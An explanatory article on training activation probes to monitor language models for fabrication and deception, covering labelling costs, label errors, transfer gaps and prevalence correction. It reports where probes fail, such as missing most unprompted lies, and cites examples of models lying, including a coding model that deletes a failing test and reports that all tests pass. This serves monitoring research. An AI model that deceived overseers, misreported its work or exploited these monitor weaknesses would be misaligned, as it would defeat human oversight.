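# Labelling cost and label errors when training probes on a language model's own outputs

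## How a probe gets its training examples and labels

A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations and scores the text for some property, such as whether a citation is made up or an answer is a lie. Researchers first used probes to study what neural networks represent, and developers now also use them to monitor deployed models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work behind the probes that Google DeepMind runs on its Gemini models to catch requests for help with cyber attacks. A probe learns from examples that someone has to supply and label. This is difficult for fabrication or deception, because the text a developer can get most easily may differ from the text the probe will score in use.

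### Activations and the linear probe

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for each token, called activations. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model that appears repeatedly in this research, has 80 layers, each producing 8,192 activations per token. A probe usually uses activations from a single layer, and researchers differ on which. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, chose layer 31 of that model after cross-validation, while Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, used a layer 95% of the way up the stack.

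The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant, and passes the sum through a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

$$p = \sigma(w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + w_dh_d + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The values $h_1$ to $h_d$ are one token's activations, and training sets the weights $w_1$ to $w_d$ and the constant $b$. $p$ is the probe's estimated probability that the target behaviour is present. For example, if a toy model's three activations are 2, −1 and 0.5, the probe's weights are 1, 0.5 and −2, and $b = 0$, then the sum is 2 − 0.5 − 1 = 0.5, which the sigmoid converts to about 0.62.

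A probe gives each token in a reply its own score. Some probes average these scores over the whole text, while Obeso and colleagues took the highest score within each name, date or citation. The developer then picks a threshold, and the monitor flags anything that scores above it.

Training adjusts only the probe to reduce a loss, and leaves the language model frozen. For one example, the usual loss is $-\log p$ if the label is positive and $-\log(1-p)$ if it is negative, where $p$ is the probe's predicted probability of a positive label. The loss is calculated from the label even when the label is wrong. Suppose a reply contains a fabrication and the probe gives it 0.9, but the labeller has marked it clean. The loss is then 2.3 instead of 0.1, and training pushes the probe's weights away from a correct answer.

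The main expense of a probe is its training set. Running the finished probe takes almost no extra computation, because the monitored model (the one whose activations the probe reads) computes its activations anyway. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that a simple probe on Llama-3.3-70B needs about 8,200 arithmetic operations per token, compared with roughly 140 billion for prompting the same model to judge the text.

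### Four steps from prompt to activation

Building a probe's training set takes four steps: choose prompts, obtain responses, label them, and record the activations. Obeso and colleagues trained a probe to detect fabricated names, dates and citations, using replies from the monitored models themselves. McKenzie and colleagues trained a probe to detect conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm, using text written by another model, GPT-4o. Their probe classifies the situation in a conversation, not the honesty of a reply, so their work is better evidence about costs and labels than about the effect of who wrote the text.

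Prompts are easy to produce, but the selection can be lopsided. Obeso and colleagues started from 2,280 factual questions and added about ten times as many, most of them written by a language model. When they asked about little-known court cases, the models often refused to answer, and a refusal contains hardly anything to learn from. They used landmark decisions instead, so the legal part of their data covers only famous cases.

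Each model answered each question once, in up to 2,048 tokens. This takes computing time, and the developer doesn't control the mix of true and invented answers. Having another model write the text gives the developer that control, but the writing can contain words that give away the label. When McKenzie and colleagues used GPT-4o, its first attempts relied on a few such words to convey high or low stakes. They had to split the job, asking first for situations and then for messages in varied tones, lengths and languages. They then discarded samples that a simple word-counting classifier could sort. Generating the full set took about three hours.

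The two routes differ at the labelling step. If a developer asks a model for a high-stakes message, the request already supplies the label, which is called a label by construction. It adds no labelling cost unless someone checks it. McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o rate each sample from 1 to 10 for stakes and for confidence, and discarded samples that were ambiguous or uncertain. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, used a stricter check for two of his three test suites. Two judges (language models prompted to label text) had to agree with the label by construction, and 30–40% of the samples were then verified by hand.

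Replies from the monitored model come with no such label. Obeso and colleagues gave theirs to Claude 4 Sonnet with web search, which picked out each name, date or citation and looked for evidence. They call the method expensive and published the labelled data so others wouldn't have to repeat the work. A human checker agreed with Claude on 84% of 50 sampled items. In a second test, they planted 904 errors in 100 rewritten Wikipedia passages. Claude caught 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the items it extracted from unaltered text. Wikipedia facts are probably easier to look up than what a model invents, so performance on real replies may well be worse. Items also counted as fabricated when the search was inconclusive, which turns some true but obscure facts into positives.

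To record the activations, the developer runs every text through the monitored model and stores the resulting numbers. McKenzie and colleagues did this with two high-end graphics processors and stored about 414 gigabytes for less than $10 a month. Training a probe on the stored activations took two hours at most. Errors at this step come mainly from what the developer leaves out. Checkervarty cut conversations off at 1,024 tokens, so later text could not affect his probes. Kramár and colleagues left long inputs out of training because including them raised the cost more than tenfold, and found that existing probe designs then did badly on long inputs.

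### Sampled, instructed and written examples

The source of a training example matters as much as its content. A *sampled output* is text that the monitored model generated without being told to show the target behaviour. An *instructed output* is text that the monitored model generated after being told to show or avoid the behaviour. A *written example* comes from a person, a template or another model, and the monitored model only reads it.

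For a written example, a person might type a fake confession ("I moved the money and hid it from the auditors") and run it through the monitored model. The activations then come from the model reading someone else's admission.

If a different model invents a citation without being prompted to, and a developer uses the passage to train the probe, the passage is a written example for the monitored model. It is easy to misclassify because the fabrication is genuine, and the passage would count as a sampled output if the other model were the one being monitored. The way the passage was produced also doesn't supply a label, because nobody asked for a false citation, so someone has to look the citation up.

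If the developer tells the monitored model to lie and keeps the answer, the result is an instructed output. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) obtained lies by prompting models this way and by fine-tuning models on dialogues in which one persona always tells the truth and another always lies. The label comes from the instruction and may be wrong. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that a model playing a deceptive character may not intend to mislead anyone, much as an actor doesn't. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a scenario in which it guards a secret facility and has to hide a security breach from the President. It surrounded its lie with descriptions of its own rigid posture and unwavering gaze, which looks much more like fiction writing than an attempt to fool the user.

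Finally, an example can be a sampled output, such as when a user asks the monitored model an ordinary question and the answer cites a paper that does not exist. A fabrication monitor has to catch outputs like this.

Real data sets can be harder to classify as sampled or instructed. Obeso and colleagues ended their long-form questions by asking for as many specific names, dates and numbers as possible. This gives a model more chances to fabricate, but they did not ask for anything false, so the replies still count as sampled. The honesty data in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) is a harder case. Tyagi and Heimersheim call it "on-policy", which is right in that the monitored model wrote the answers. But in their example prompt, a boss gives the wrong year for the Eiffel Tower and the assistant is ordered to agree, so an answer to it is an instructed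 output.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) also uses "on-policy" broadly, for any text generated by the model under study. The prompts are therefore needed to tell whether a behaviour described this way was spontaneous. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) gives its judge separate flags for deception that originates with the model and deception that an instruction induced, but then merges both into a single positive label.

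Domain, meaning the topic and format of the text, is a separate factor. Tyagi and Heimersheim pair their honesty data with an "off-policy" task, sorting spam from ordinary email. The two tasks differ in domain, in authorship, in whether anyone instructed the behaviour, and in the model probed. If a probe did better on one task, that result alone wouldn't show which difference was responsible.

### Counting a labeller's mistakes

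Suppose a judge labels 1,000 sampled outputs, and careful human review then establishes which of them contain fabrications. The counts below are invented, but the error rates are close to those of Obeso and colleagues' judge on the Wikipedia passages.

| | Truly fabricated | Truly sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge marks positive | 40 | 152 | 192 |
| Judge marks negative | 10 | 798 | 808 |
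| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

*Prevalence* is the share of actual positives in the pool, 50 out of 1,000, or 5%. *Sensitivity*, often called recall in machine learning, is the share of actual positives that the judge marks positive, 40 out of 50, or 80%. *Specificity* is the share of actual negatives that it marks negative, 798 out of 950, or 84%. *Precision* is the share of the judge's positives that are real, 40 out of 192, or about 21%. The judge is right about most outputs, but nearly four in five of those it marks as fabrications are sound.

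Precision is this low because fabrications are rare in the pool. If the same judge labelled 500 fabricated and 500 sound outputs, it would mark 400 of the first group and 80 of the second as fabricated, for a precision of 83%. The same effect is long established in medical testing. Sensitivity and specificity are generally treated as stable for a given test, as *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* explains, while precision changes with prevalence. *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests* points out that researchers set the prevalence in a study by choosing which patients to include. Probe researchers also set the prevalence when they choose test examples. McKenzie and colleagues, Tyagi and Heimersheim, and Checkervarty all tested on sets in which half the examples were positive, so precision measured on those sets would not carry over to ordinary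 traffic.

All these figures depend on the columns headed "truly", which come from a *trusted label*, the most reliable one available. According to *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*, doctors increasingly say "reference standard" instead of "gold standard", because the gold standards were open to doubt. Human review of a model's outputs should be treated with the same caution.

Each threshold on a probe's scores produces its own table of counts, and a lower threshold catches more fabrications but also flags more sound text. *AUROC* (often just AUC) summarizes all thresholds in one number, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive above a randomly chosen negative, with ties counting half. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table gives a crude example if "marked positive" is treated as a high score and "marked negative" as a low one.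 There are 50 × 950 = 47,500 pairs of one fabricated and one sound output. The fabricated output has the higher score in 40 × 798 = 31,920 of them, and another 14,060 are ties, so the AUROC is (31,920 + 7,030) / 47,500 = 0.82.

AUROC does not depend on prevalence, so it is useful for comparing probes but a poor guide to how many alarms will be false. A probe with a high AUROC can also perform poorly at the threshold someone would want to use. McKenzie and colleagues report a mean AUROC above 0.91, but their best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations at a threshold that flags 1% of harmless ones.

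### Cheap labels or the right text

A developer who needs fifty fabricated citations can have another model write them, so that the label of each is known in advance. According to Checkervarty, this is the standard method, because labelled conversations are scarcest for the behaviours people most want to monitor. The weakness is that the monitored model only reads these citations, and its activations while reading them may not resemble its activations while fabricating one.

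Sampled outputs avoid that problem because the probe will be used on outputs like them, but the developer has to find the positives. At the 5% prevalence in the table, getting fifty positives means generating and labelling about 1,000 outputs. A judge like the one above would miss ten of the fifty and flag the other forty along with 152 false positives, so a human reviewer would then have to check all 192 flagged outputs.

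## Written and instructed examples, and how they differ from sampled outputs

A developer who trains a probe on cheap text and then runs it on real outputs relies on five assumptions:

1. The generator followed its instructions, so the labels are right.
2. The positives and negatives differ only in the target behaviour, so the probe has nothing else to learn.
3. A probe that works on the topics and formats of the training text also works on those it meets in use.
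4. The monitored model's activations on someone else's text resemble its activations on its own.
5. A behaviour that a model shows on instruction looks the same in its activations as the same behaviour unprompted.

A developer can check the labels and the wording without any sampled outputs. The rest of the list concerns the *transfer gap*, which is the AUROC a probe loses when it learns from one kind of example and then monitors another. Differences in domain, authorship and whether anyone instructed the behaviour can each cause a gap. Most experiments change more than one of these at once, so finding out which assumption failed takes some care.

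### When the generator does not follow its instructions

A label assigned by construction records what someone asked for, so it is wrong whenever the text turns out differently. When McKenzie and colleagues asked GPT-4o for high-stakes messages, one result was a sentence about disclosing an error because honesty must prevail. Without more context, the error could be serious or trivial. They discarded this sample, along with others, after GPT-4o rated them.

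Models told to deceive also comply unevenly. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, gave Llama-3.1-70B scenarios containing a true fact and told it to answer a question honestly, to fabricate something, or to leave something out. A judge then scored the replies for deception from 0 to 100. Under honest instructions, the average scores were 0.0 for fabrication and 1.1 for omission. Under deceptive instructions, they were 92.8 for fabrication but only 80.2 for omission. These averages don't show how many replies failed to follow the instructions, but the honest labels seem more reliable than the omission labels. Luikham still took the labels for the instructed examples directly from the prompt.

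In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) sought one truthful and one deceptive reply to each prompt, both from the monitored model. They usually got the deceptive replies by adding an instruction that encouraged deception, and they kept only replies that a judge confirmed. About 90% of the prompts produced a verified pair, and they dropped the rest. Checking the replies requires some of the labelling that the method was supposed to avoid.

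Labels are easier to check for factual questions, because the correct answers are known. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes the rule in Liars' Bench, a data set of model replies labelled as honest or as lies. A reply counts as an instructed lie only if the model was told to deceive, its answer is wrong, and it normally answers the same question correctly. The last condition excludes honest mistakes. Suppose a model mistakes Sydney for the capital of Australia. If it answers "Sydney" when instructed to lie, it has ignored the instruction, and if it answers "Canberra", it has tried to lie but told the truth. Labelling by the instruction alone would count both answers as lies. A long reply about a company's safety record has no answer key to check against.

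Some researchers train a model to hold a hidden belief or goal, instead of telling it to lie, and call the result a model organism. Cooney and Africa (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found that existing model organisms often didn't verifiably believe the opposite of what they said. This makes earlier results hard to interpret, whether the detector succeeded or failed. Cooney and Africa built 13 new model organisms and verified the hidden beliefs in the models' written reasoning, which added a lot of work to a method that was meant to supply the labels through training alone.

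### Giveaway words

Even if every label is correct, a probe may learn something other than the behaviour, because training selects for any feature that separates the two classes. The telltale words in GPT-4o's first high-stakes and low-stakes messages were one such feature.

To avoid them, McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o write pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, for a given topic, group of people and type of harm. For example, when the topic was the environment, the group was teachers and students, and the harm was permanent, the high-stakes situation was a class finding dead fish near a chemical plant, and the low-stakes one was a class whose composting project was losing participants. GPT-4o then wrote a message for each situation and was told to keep the two messages as similar as possible. The finished set had about 8,000 messages.

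Pairing keeps the topic, tone and language the same on both sides, so a probe can't infer the label from them. The vocabulary still differs. In the example, the anxious resident of the coastal town writes about "irreversible damage", while the anxious teacher writes about "waning interest". The word-counting classifier that helped filter the set reached 88.9% accuracy on the training data, though McKenzie and colleagues don't make clear whether they measured this before or after the filtering. Its most predictive words included "crisis" and "emergency" on one side and "minor", "simple" and "whiskers" on the other.

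Some of these clues are legitimate, since people in an emergency do use the word "emergency". But they can mislead the probe when the word doesn't match the situation. The finished probe sometimes misjudged serious situations described with phrases like "minor wound". It flagged a message about going through an emergency exit to collect a food delivery, but stopped flagging it once the researchers deleted "emergency". It could also miss prompts that advocated "responsible money laundering". These failures come from about 100 messages written to fool the probe, so they don't give an error rate. However, a classifier trained on word statistics alone did much worse than the probe on outside data, so the probe had learned more than vocabulary.

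A probe trained on instructed outputs can score well on them by detecting the instruction, which is missing when a model lies unprompted. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares the training data of eight earlier probes, including one by Cooney and Africa. For that probe, Cooney and Africa told the model to be honest or deceptive in the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) and then asked it where various cities are. DolusChat, a data set by Cundy and Gleave (2025), avoids this problem. It has about 65,000 pairs of replies, one truthful and one dishonest. Both replies in a pair answer the same question under the same system prompt, so the prompt carries no information about the label.

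Luikham's instructed examples don't have this protection. A probe trained on them separated the honest from the deceptive replies perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000. Instructed lies may be blatant, or the probe may have learned to recognise the instruction, in which case its score is little evidence that it can detect lying.

### A change of domain

Obeso and colleagues isolated the effect of domain by training linear probes on two kinds of answers sampled from Llama-3.1-8B: short answers to trivia questions, and long answers full of names and dates. A developer would much rather label the short ones, because each contains a single claim that is easy to check.

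On long answers, the probes trained on short answers scored about 0.10 AUROC below those trained on long ones. More data improved the short-answer probes, but the gap stayed about the same at every training size. On short answers, the probes trained on long answers scored less than 0.05 below those trained on short ones. So a developer who can afford to label only one kind would do better to label long answers, despite the cost. Part of the 0.10 gap may come from the labels, since the researchers labelled only the answer itself in a short reply but every name, date and citation in a long one.

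Changing the topic seems to hurt a probe's performance less than changing the format. Obeso and colleagues also trained probes on a mixture of long and short answers and tested them on long medical answers, though the training data included no medical prompts. The linear probe on Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.873 on these, 0.867 on the general questions it had trained on, and 0.864 on solutions to mathematics problems, which contain no people or citations to invent. The scores are only roughly comparable because some test sets are easier than others, but neither new topic shows a loss close to 0.10.

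The probe of McKenzie and colleagues lost more, with its AUROC falling from above 0.99 on held-out synthetic messages to about 0.916 on six outside data sets, which included doctors' notes, social media posts and conversations in which a model uses software tools. The average length in these sets ranged from 23 to 804 tokens, compared with 99 in the synthetic set. The drop did not show up in tests within the synthetic data, where a probe trained on messages of one language, tone, length or style did about as well on the others. The researchers had built in that variety deliberately, but the outside data varied in ways they hadn't planned for.

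Training a detector on one dataset and using it on another may mainly increase false alarms. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained detectors on MASK, a set of 1,000 examples with varied pressure to deceive, and used them on DolusChat. On Qwen models, a detector set to catch 90% of lies wrongly flagged more than 30% of truthful replies. Detectors trained on DolusChat itself flagged under 3%, except on the smallest models. The detectors transferred much better on Llama models, so results from one model family may not hold for another.

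Kramár and colleagues found that conversations with many turns and very long inputs are both difficult for probes. They point out that language models themselves do worse on both, so a probe that depends on a model's activations could be expected to do worse too.

These results undermine the assumption that a probe carries over to new formats, but they don't show that the training text has to be sampled. The short trivia answers were sampled and still made poor training data for long answers. Developers can often fix this by choosing prompts that resemble those in real use, which they can also do with written examples.

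### A change of author

A language model computes each token's activations from that token and everything before it, whether it is reading the text or generating it. So if a developer pastes a model's reply back in after the same prompt, the activations are the same as when the model generated it, apart from rounding. Luikham recorded activations this way, from saved replies.

Authorship therefore affects the model's activations only through the text. When a model generates a false date, its activations just before the date produced it, but when the same model reads a false date in someone else's text, its activations at that point may have made a different date, or no date, more likely. This difference should hurt a probe more if it relies on what led to the error than if it relies on signs that remain after the error appears in the text.

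For fabrications, training a probe on another model's answers appears to reduce performance only slightly. Obeso and colleagues trained one probe for Mistral-Small-24B on that model's own answers and another on answers from Llama-3.1-8B, and the two probes' AUROCs were within 0.02 of each other. When they trained probes on a model's own answers and tested them on answers from other models, AUROC typically fell by 0.02 to 0.04.

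Two details make the result less certain for a plain linear probe. The probes used LoRA adapters, which are small trainable additions to the language model's layers and might help a probe adjust to unfamiliar text. The training sets may also have differed in size. In their main data collection, Obeso and colleagues gathered 8,000 long answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 2,000 from the Mistral model. If the comparison used all of them, the extra data could have hidden a drop in performance from training on another model's text.

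Still, there is good reason to expect fabrication to transfer, because a model can fail to recognise a made-up name regardless of who made it up. The scores fit this explanation. Probes on larger models did better on every model's answers, and all the probes did better on answers from smaller models. Obeso and colleagues suggest that a large model may state true facts that the small model hasn't learned, which the small model's probe may then flag as fabrications. The larger models also had larger adapters, which may explain some of their probes' advantage. For fabrication, then, the assumption about authorship mostly holds, and developers can reuse labelled answers from another model.

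For some monitors, authorship isn't an issue. A probe for high-stakes conversations or for requests to help with a cyber attack mainly has to judge what the user wrote. The monitored model reads user text both when the probe is trained and when it is used, so written examples are suitable, provided they resemble what real users write.

The 0.02 result for fabrication is no reason to expect a similar result for behaviours that depend on the writer's intent. Suppose a coding model deletes a failing test and then reports that all tests pass. If a second model reads only the report, nothing in the text indicates a lie, so its activations can't contain a signal for the probe to learn, even though a developer could label the report as a lie. If the transcript also shows the deletion, the second model may register the contradiction, but a probe trained on this might only detect contradictions.

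The closest experiment on deception had a worse result than the one on fabrication. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a detector on DolusChat, whose replies come from people or leading commercial models, and tested it on Llama models' replies to the same kind of prompt. The AUROC fell and false alarms rose sharply. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the detector flagged more than half of the truthful replies when set to catch nearly all lies. A detector trained and tested on the 70-billion-parameter model's own replies gave few false alarms when set to catch up to 90% of lies. The researchers conclude that a detector meant for a model's own replies should be trained on such replies.

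This does not prove that the difference was due to intent. DolusChat's replies are terser than Llama's, so the format changed along with the author. At 70 billion parameters, a detector trained on Llama's replies also raised many more false alarms on DolusChat's, as we would expect from a mismatch in style. Hollinsworth and colleagues also studied only deception that a reader could detect from the conversation, which leaves out cases like the deleted test. And most of Llama's lies in this experiment were instructed, so the detector trained on them had very few examples of unprompted lying.

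### Instructed and unprompted lies

An instruction to lie can change how a model represents truth. *Localizing Lying in Llama* (2023) describes an experiment in which a Llama model answered true-or-false questions under system prompts instructing it either to be honest or to lie. The researchers trained probes under one prompt and tested them under the other. In the early and middle layers, many probes transferred well, with accuracies of up to 90%. After about layer 23, the accuracy of many fell as low as 10%. Guessing would give 50%, so these probes were still picking up a signal, but it had reversed. One explanation is that the model first computes whether the statement is true and then flips the result to lie.

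That experiment involved no unprompted lies. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn (2025) tested whether probes trained on instructed deception also detect unprompted deception. As Luikham describes their work, they trained probes on models instructed to be honest or deceptive, then tested them in scenarios where the model deceives without being told to, such as one about insider trading. According to *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, one of their training sets replaces the explicit instructions with simple role-play scenarios. Hollinsworth et al. and McKenzie et al. both cite the work as evidence that deception probes can generalise.

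Older evidence supports the same conclusion. After a suspected lie, the detector in *How to Catch an AI Liar* asks the model a fixed set of unrelated yes-or-no questions and classifies the answers, without using activations. It was trained on lies that GPT-3.5 told on instruction, yet it also worked on lies told to agree with a user and on lies in a sales setting. Instructed lies evidently have something in common with other lies, at least in how those models behaved afterwards.

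Luikham measured the transfer in both directions on Llama-3.1-70B. In the unprompted scenarios, the model had an incentive to deceive but no instruction to do so. A judge labelled its replies, which are sampled outputs under the definitions used here.

| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed replies | Instructed replies | 1.000 |
| Unprompted replies | Instructed replies | 0.999 |
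| Unprompted replies | Unprompted replies | 0.981 |
| Instructed replies | Unprompted replies | 0.918 |

Probes trained on instructed replies lost 0.063 AUROC when tested on unprompted ones, while probes trained on unprompted replies lost almost nothing when tested on instructed ones. Luikham suggests that unprompted lies leave subtler traces, so a probe that can detect them can also detect the more obvious instructed lies. The judge's noisier labels may also have kept the probe from relying on features specific to the setting.

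The activations overlap only partly. Luikham computed the direction that separates deceptive from honest replies in each setting and compared the two directions by their cosine, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if unrelated. The cosine was 0.52 for fabrications and 0.44 for omissions, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance.

The difference was clearer on a harder task, which was to tell fabrications, omissions and honest replies apart. A classifier that Luikham trained on instructed replies correctly identified only 16% of unprompted fabrications and 39% of unprompted omissions, while random guessing would get about 33% of each. It recognised 99.5% of the honest replies, which suggests that it classified many lies as honest.

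Even the 0.918 probably overstates the performance a developer could expect. The probe was trained on the last token of the prompt and applied to the tokens of the reply, a combination chosen because it transferred best. A developer with no labelled unprompted lies could not know to choose it. The study also covers a single model, and GPT-5 mini wrote the scenarios.

Hollinsworth and colleagues found a much larger gap. They scored instructed lies separately from lies the model told without any added instruction. They measured how often the detector scored a lie above the truthful reply to the same prompt. A detector can't raise its score on this paired version of AUROC by recognising prompts that tend to produce lies. For instructed lies, the score was between 0.90 and 1.00. For uninstructed lies on the 70-billion-parameter model, it was 0.53 for a detector trained on DolusChat's replies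 and 0.72 for one trained on the model's own replies. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 0.54 and 0.61.

Hollinsworth and colleagues consider the missed lies too subtle to be strong evidence that the detector is broken. In one case, a religious leader asks whether his donation shipments are safe. The truthful and deceptive replies both call the system highly effective, then admit that explosives got through undetected. The detector scored both replies 0.09, and many human readers would also struggle to tell them apart.

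Wrong labels could account for some of the gap, but probably not for most of it. If the detector gets the ranking right for 95% of correctly labelled pairs and 50% of mislabelled ones, about 93% of the pairs would have to be mislabelled to bring the result down to 0.53. It seems more likely that most of the lies are real but mild. A model instructed to deceive is likely to lie plainly, while a model that misleads unprompted may only omit or soften something.

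The subtlety may also explain why the two studies disagree so much. Luikham filtered the unprompted replies before training and testing, which may have left clearer cases. The study also compared lies with honest replies to different prompts, but the difference in prompts doesn't seem to explain much of the result, since a probe on the last token before the reply reached only 0.60.

The detector scored higher when it learned from the model's own replies (0.72 against 0.53). Chance probably doesn't explain the difference, since the test had 122 unprompted lies and each score has a standard error of about 0.04. The cause is less clear. Authorship may matter more for unprompted lies than for instructed ones, or the detector may have benefited from the few unprompted lies in its training data. Hollinsworth and colleagues say in one part of the paper that 27–29% of deceptive replies were unprompted,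 but their test counts give 9% for the smaller model and 4% for the larger.

The assumption that instructed behaviour matches unprompted behaviour has the most evidence against it of the five, at least for deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda's objection that a model told to deceive may only be playing a part is a reason to expect the two to differ. Cooney and Africa tested four detectors on prompted lying across 31 open models and found that all four improved as the models became more capable. But after also testing the detectors on the model organisms with verified beliefs, they concluded that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

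A developer can expose the problem by reporting results separately for each kind of lie. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* describes such a test, in which the researchers used Liars' Bench to score their trained probes on three further settings. In the first, the model denies knowing an answer because the user has stated a harmful purpose. In the second, it picks a different answer from the one it gives under neutral conditions. In the third, it claims the opposite of its established description of itself.

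A detector can have a high combined score and still miss most unprompted lies, which are the ones that matter. On the 70-billion-parameter model, Hollinsworth and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.98 over all lies, but at the threshold they used, the detector caught 2% of the unprompted ones. These made up 122 of the 2,928 lies in the test, so missing nearly all of them barely affected the combined score.

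## Rare behaviours and the cost of a verified positive

Behaviours such as unprompted lying are rare partly because developers train models to avoid them. Tyagi and Heimersheim also consider the possibility that a deceptive model might misbehave only when it believes nobody will notice. In either case, a developer who wants sampled positives has to generate and check many outputs without the behaviour to find the few that show it.

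### What one verified positive costs

Suppose 0.5% of a model's outputs show some behaviour, and a judge detects it with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98. Out of 10,000 outputs, 50 are positive, and the judge flags 45 of them. It also flags 2% of the 9,950 negatives, which is 199 outputs. Of the 244 flagged outputs, 45 are true positives, a precision of 18%. If 30% of the outputs showed the behaviour, the same judge would flag 2,700 positives and 140 negatives, for a precision of 95%.

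For any prevalence $\pi$, sensitivity $Se$ and specificity $Sp$, *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the formula:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\,Se}{\pi\,Se + (1-\pi)(1-Sp)}$$

At 18%, the flagged outputs are too unreliable to use as training positives, so a person has to check them. In this two-stage method, the judge reads every output and the person reads only what the judge flags. Let $g$ be the cost of generating one output, $j$ the cost of judging it, and $r$ the cost of one human check. A share $\pi\,Se$ of all outputs ends up as verified positives, so finding one takes $1/(\pi\,Se)$ outputs on average, or 222 in this example. It also takes $1/\text{precision}$ human checks, or 5.4. The cost of one verified positive is therefore:

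$$C = \frac{g+j}{\pi\,Se} + \frac{r}{\text{precision}}$$

Without a judge, the cost is $(g+r)/\pi$, because a person has to read 200 outputs to find one positive. Both formulas assume that the person makes no mistakes. For 100 verified positives, they give:

| Prevalence | Outputs to generate and judge | Human checks of flagged outputs | Human readings without a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 22,200 | 540 | 20,000 |
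| 5% | 2,200 | 140 | 2,000 |
| 30% | 370 | 105 | 330 |

The judge saves the most human readings when the behaviour is rare. At a prevalence of 0.5% it saves more than 19,000, and at 30% only about 230. Raising the prevalence from 0.5% to 5% cuts the number of outputs to judge tenfold and the number of human checks from 540 to 140. Raising it further can remove only about 40 more checks, since a human must still check each of the 100 positives.

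When a behaviour is rare, the number of human checks depends much more on the judge's specificity than on its sensitivity. Raising specificity to 0.99 would halve the judge's false positives and reduce the 540 checks to about 320. Raising sensitivity to 0.95 would halve the positives it misses, but would reduce the checks only to about 520.

Anthropic's *Pricing* page lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 2 dollars per million input tokens and 10 dollars per million output tokens, and OpenAI charges the same for GPT-6 Sol. If the judge reads 2,000 tokens (the output plus the judge's instructions) and writes 200, each output costs 0.6 cents to judge, and 22,200 outputs cost about 133 dollars. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna cost a twentieth as much, which brings the total to about 7 dollars. These figures are in line with *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026), which puts the cost of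 judging 378,000 pairs of replies at 500 dollars, or about 0.13 cents per pair.

A judge that has to look things up costs more. Anthropic charges one cent per web search and bills the results as input tokens. One search per output would add at least 222 dollars to the bill for 22,200 outputs, and a long reply full of names and dates may need several searches.

Generation can cost more than judging. If the monitored model cost as much to run as Sonnet 5.5, a 1,000-token output would cost about one cent, and 22,200 of them about 222 dollars. Without a judge, the developer would generate 20,000 outputs for 200 dollars and pay a person to read them all. The Sonnet judge adds about 155 dollars and saves about 19,500 readings. It pays for itself if a reading costs more than 0.8 cents, which is equivalent to a wage of 16 cents an hour at three minutes per output.

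### Estimating prevalence from the flags

A developer needs to know the prevalence to plan any of this, and the share of outputs that the judge flags is a poor estimate of it. In the example, the judge flags 2.44% of outputs, nearly five times the true 0.5%. Rogan and Gladen published the correction for medical tests in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). The flagged share $f$ is made up of the positives that the judge catches and the negatives that it flags by mistake:

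$$f = \pi\,Se + (1-\pi)(1-Sp)$$

Solving for the prevalence gives:

$$\pi = \frac{f + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1} = \frac{0.0244 + 0.98 - 1}{0.90 + 0.98 - 1} = \frac{0.0044}{0.88} = 0.005$$

This recovers the true 0.5% only because the example's error rates are exact. The judge would flag 2% of outputs even if none were positive, so the estimate depends on the 0.44 percentage points by which the observed rate exceeds 2%. If the developer took the specificity to be 0.985 instead of 0.98, the estimate would rise to 1.1%, and at 0.97 it would be −0.6%.

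Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that a negative corrected value means the assumed error rates could not have produced the flagged share. In practice, this often happens because the specificity was measured on too few examples. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applies the correction to a judge that checks whether recommended titles exist in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the specificity was based on three labels, and three of the four corrected values fell below zero. Edwards and colleagues correct an HIV prevalence of 5.3% to 2.4%, using a specificity measured on 32 people. The standard error is 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the corrected estimate.

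Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the correction to language-model judges and give its approximate variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\pi) = \frac{\dfrac{f(1-f)}{n} + (1-\pi)^2\,\dfrac{Sp(1-Sp)}{m_0} + \pi^2\,\dfrac{Se(1-Se)}{m_1}}{(Se+Sp-1)^2}$$

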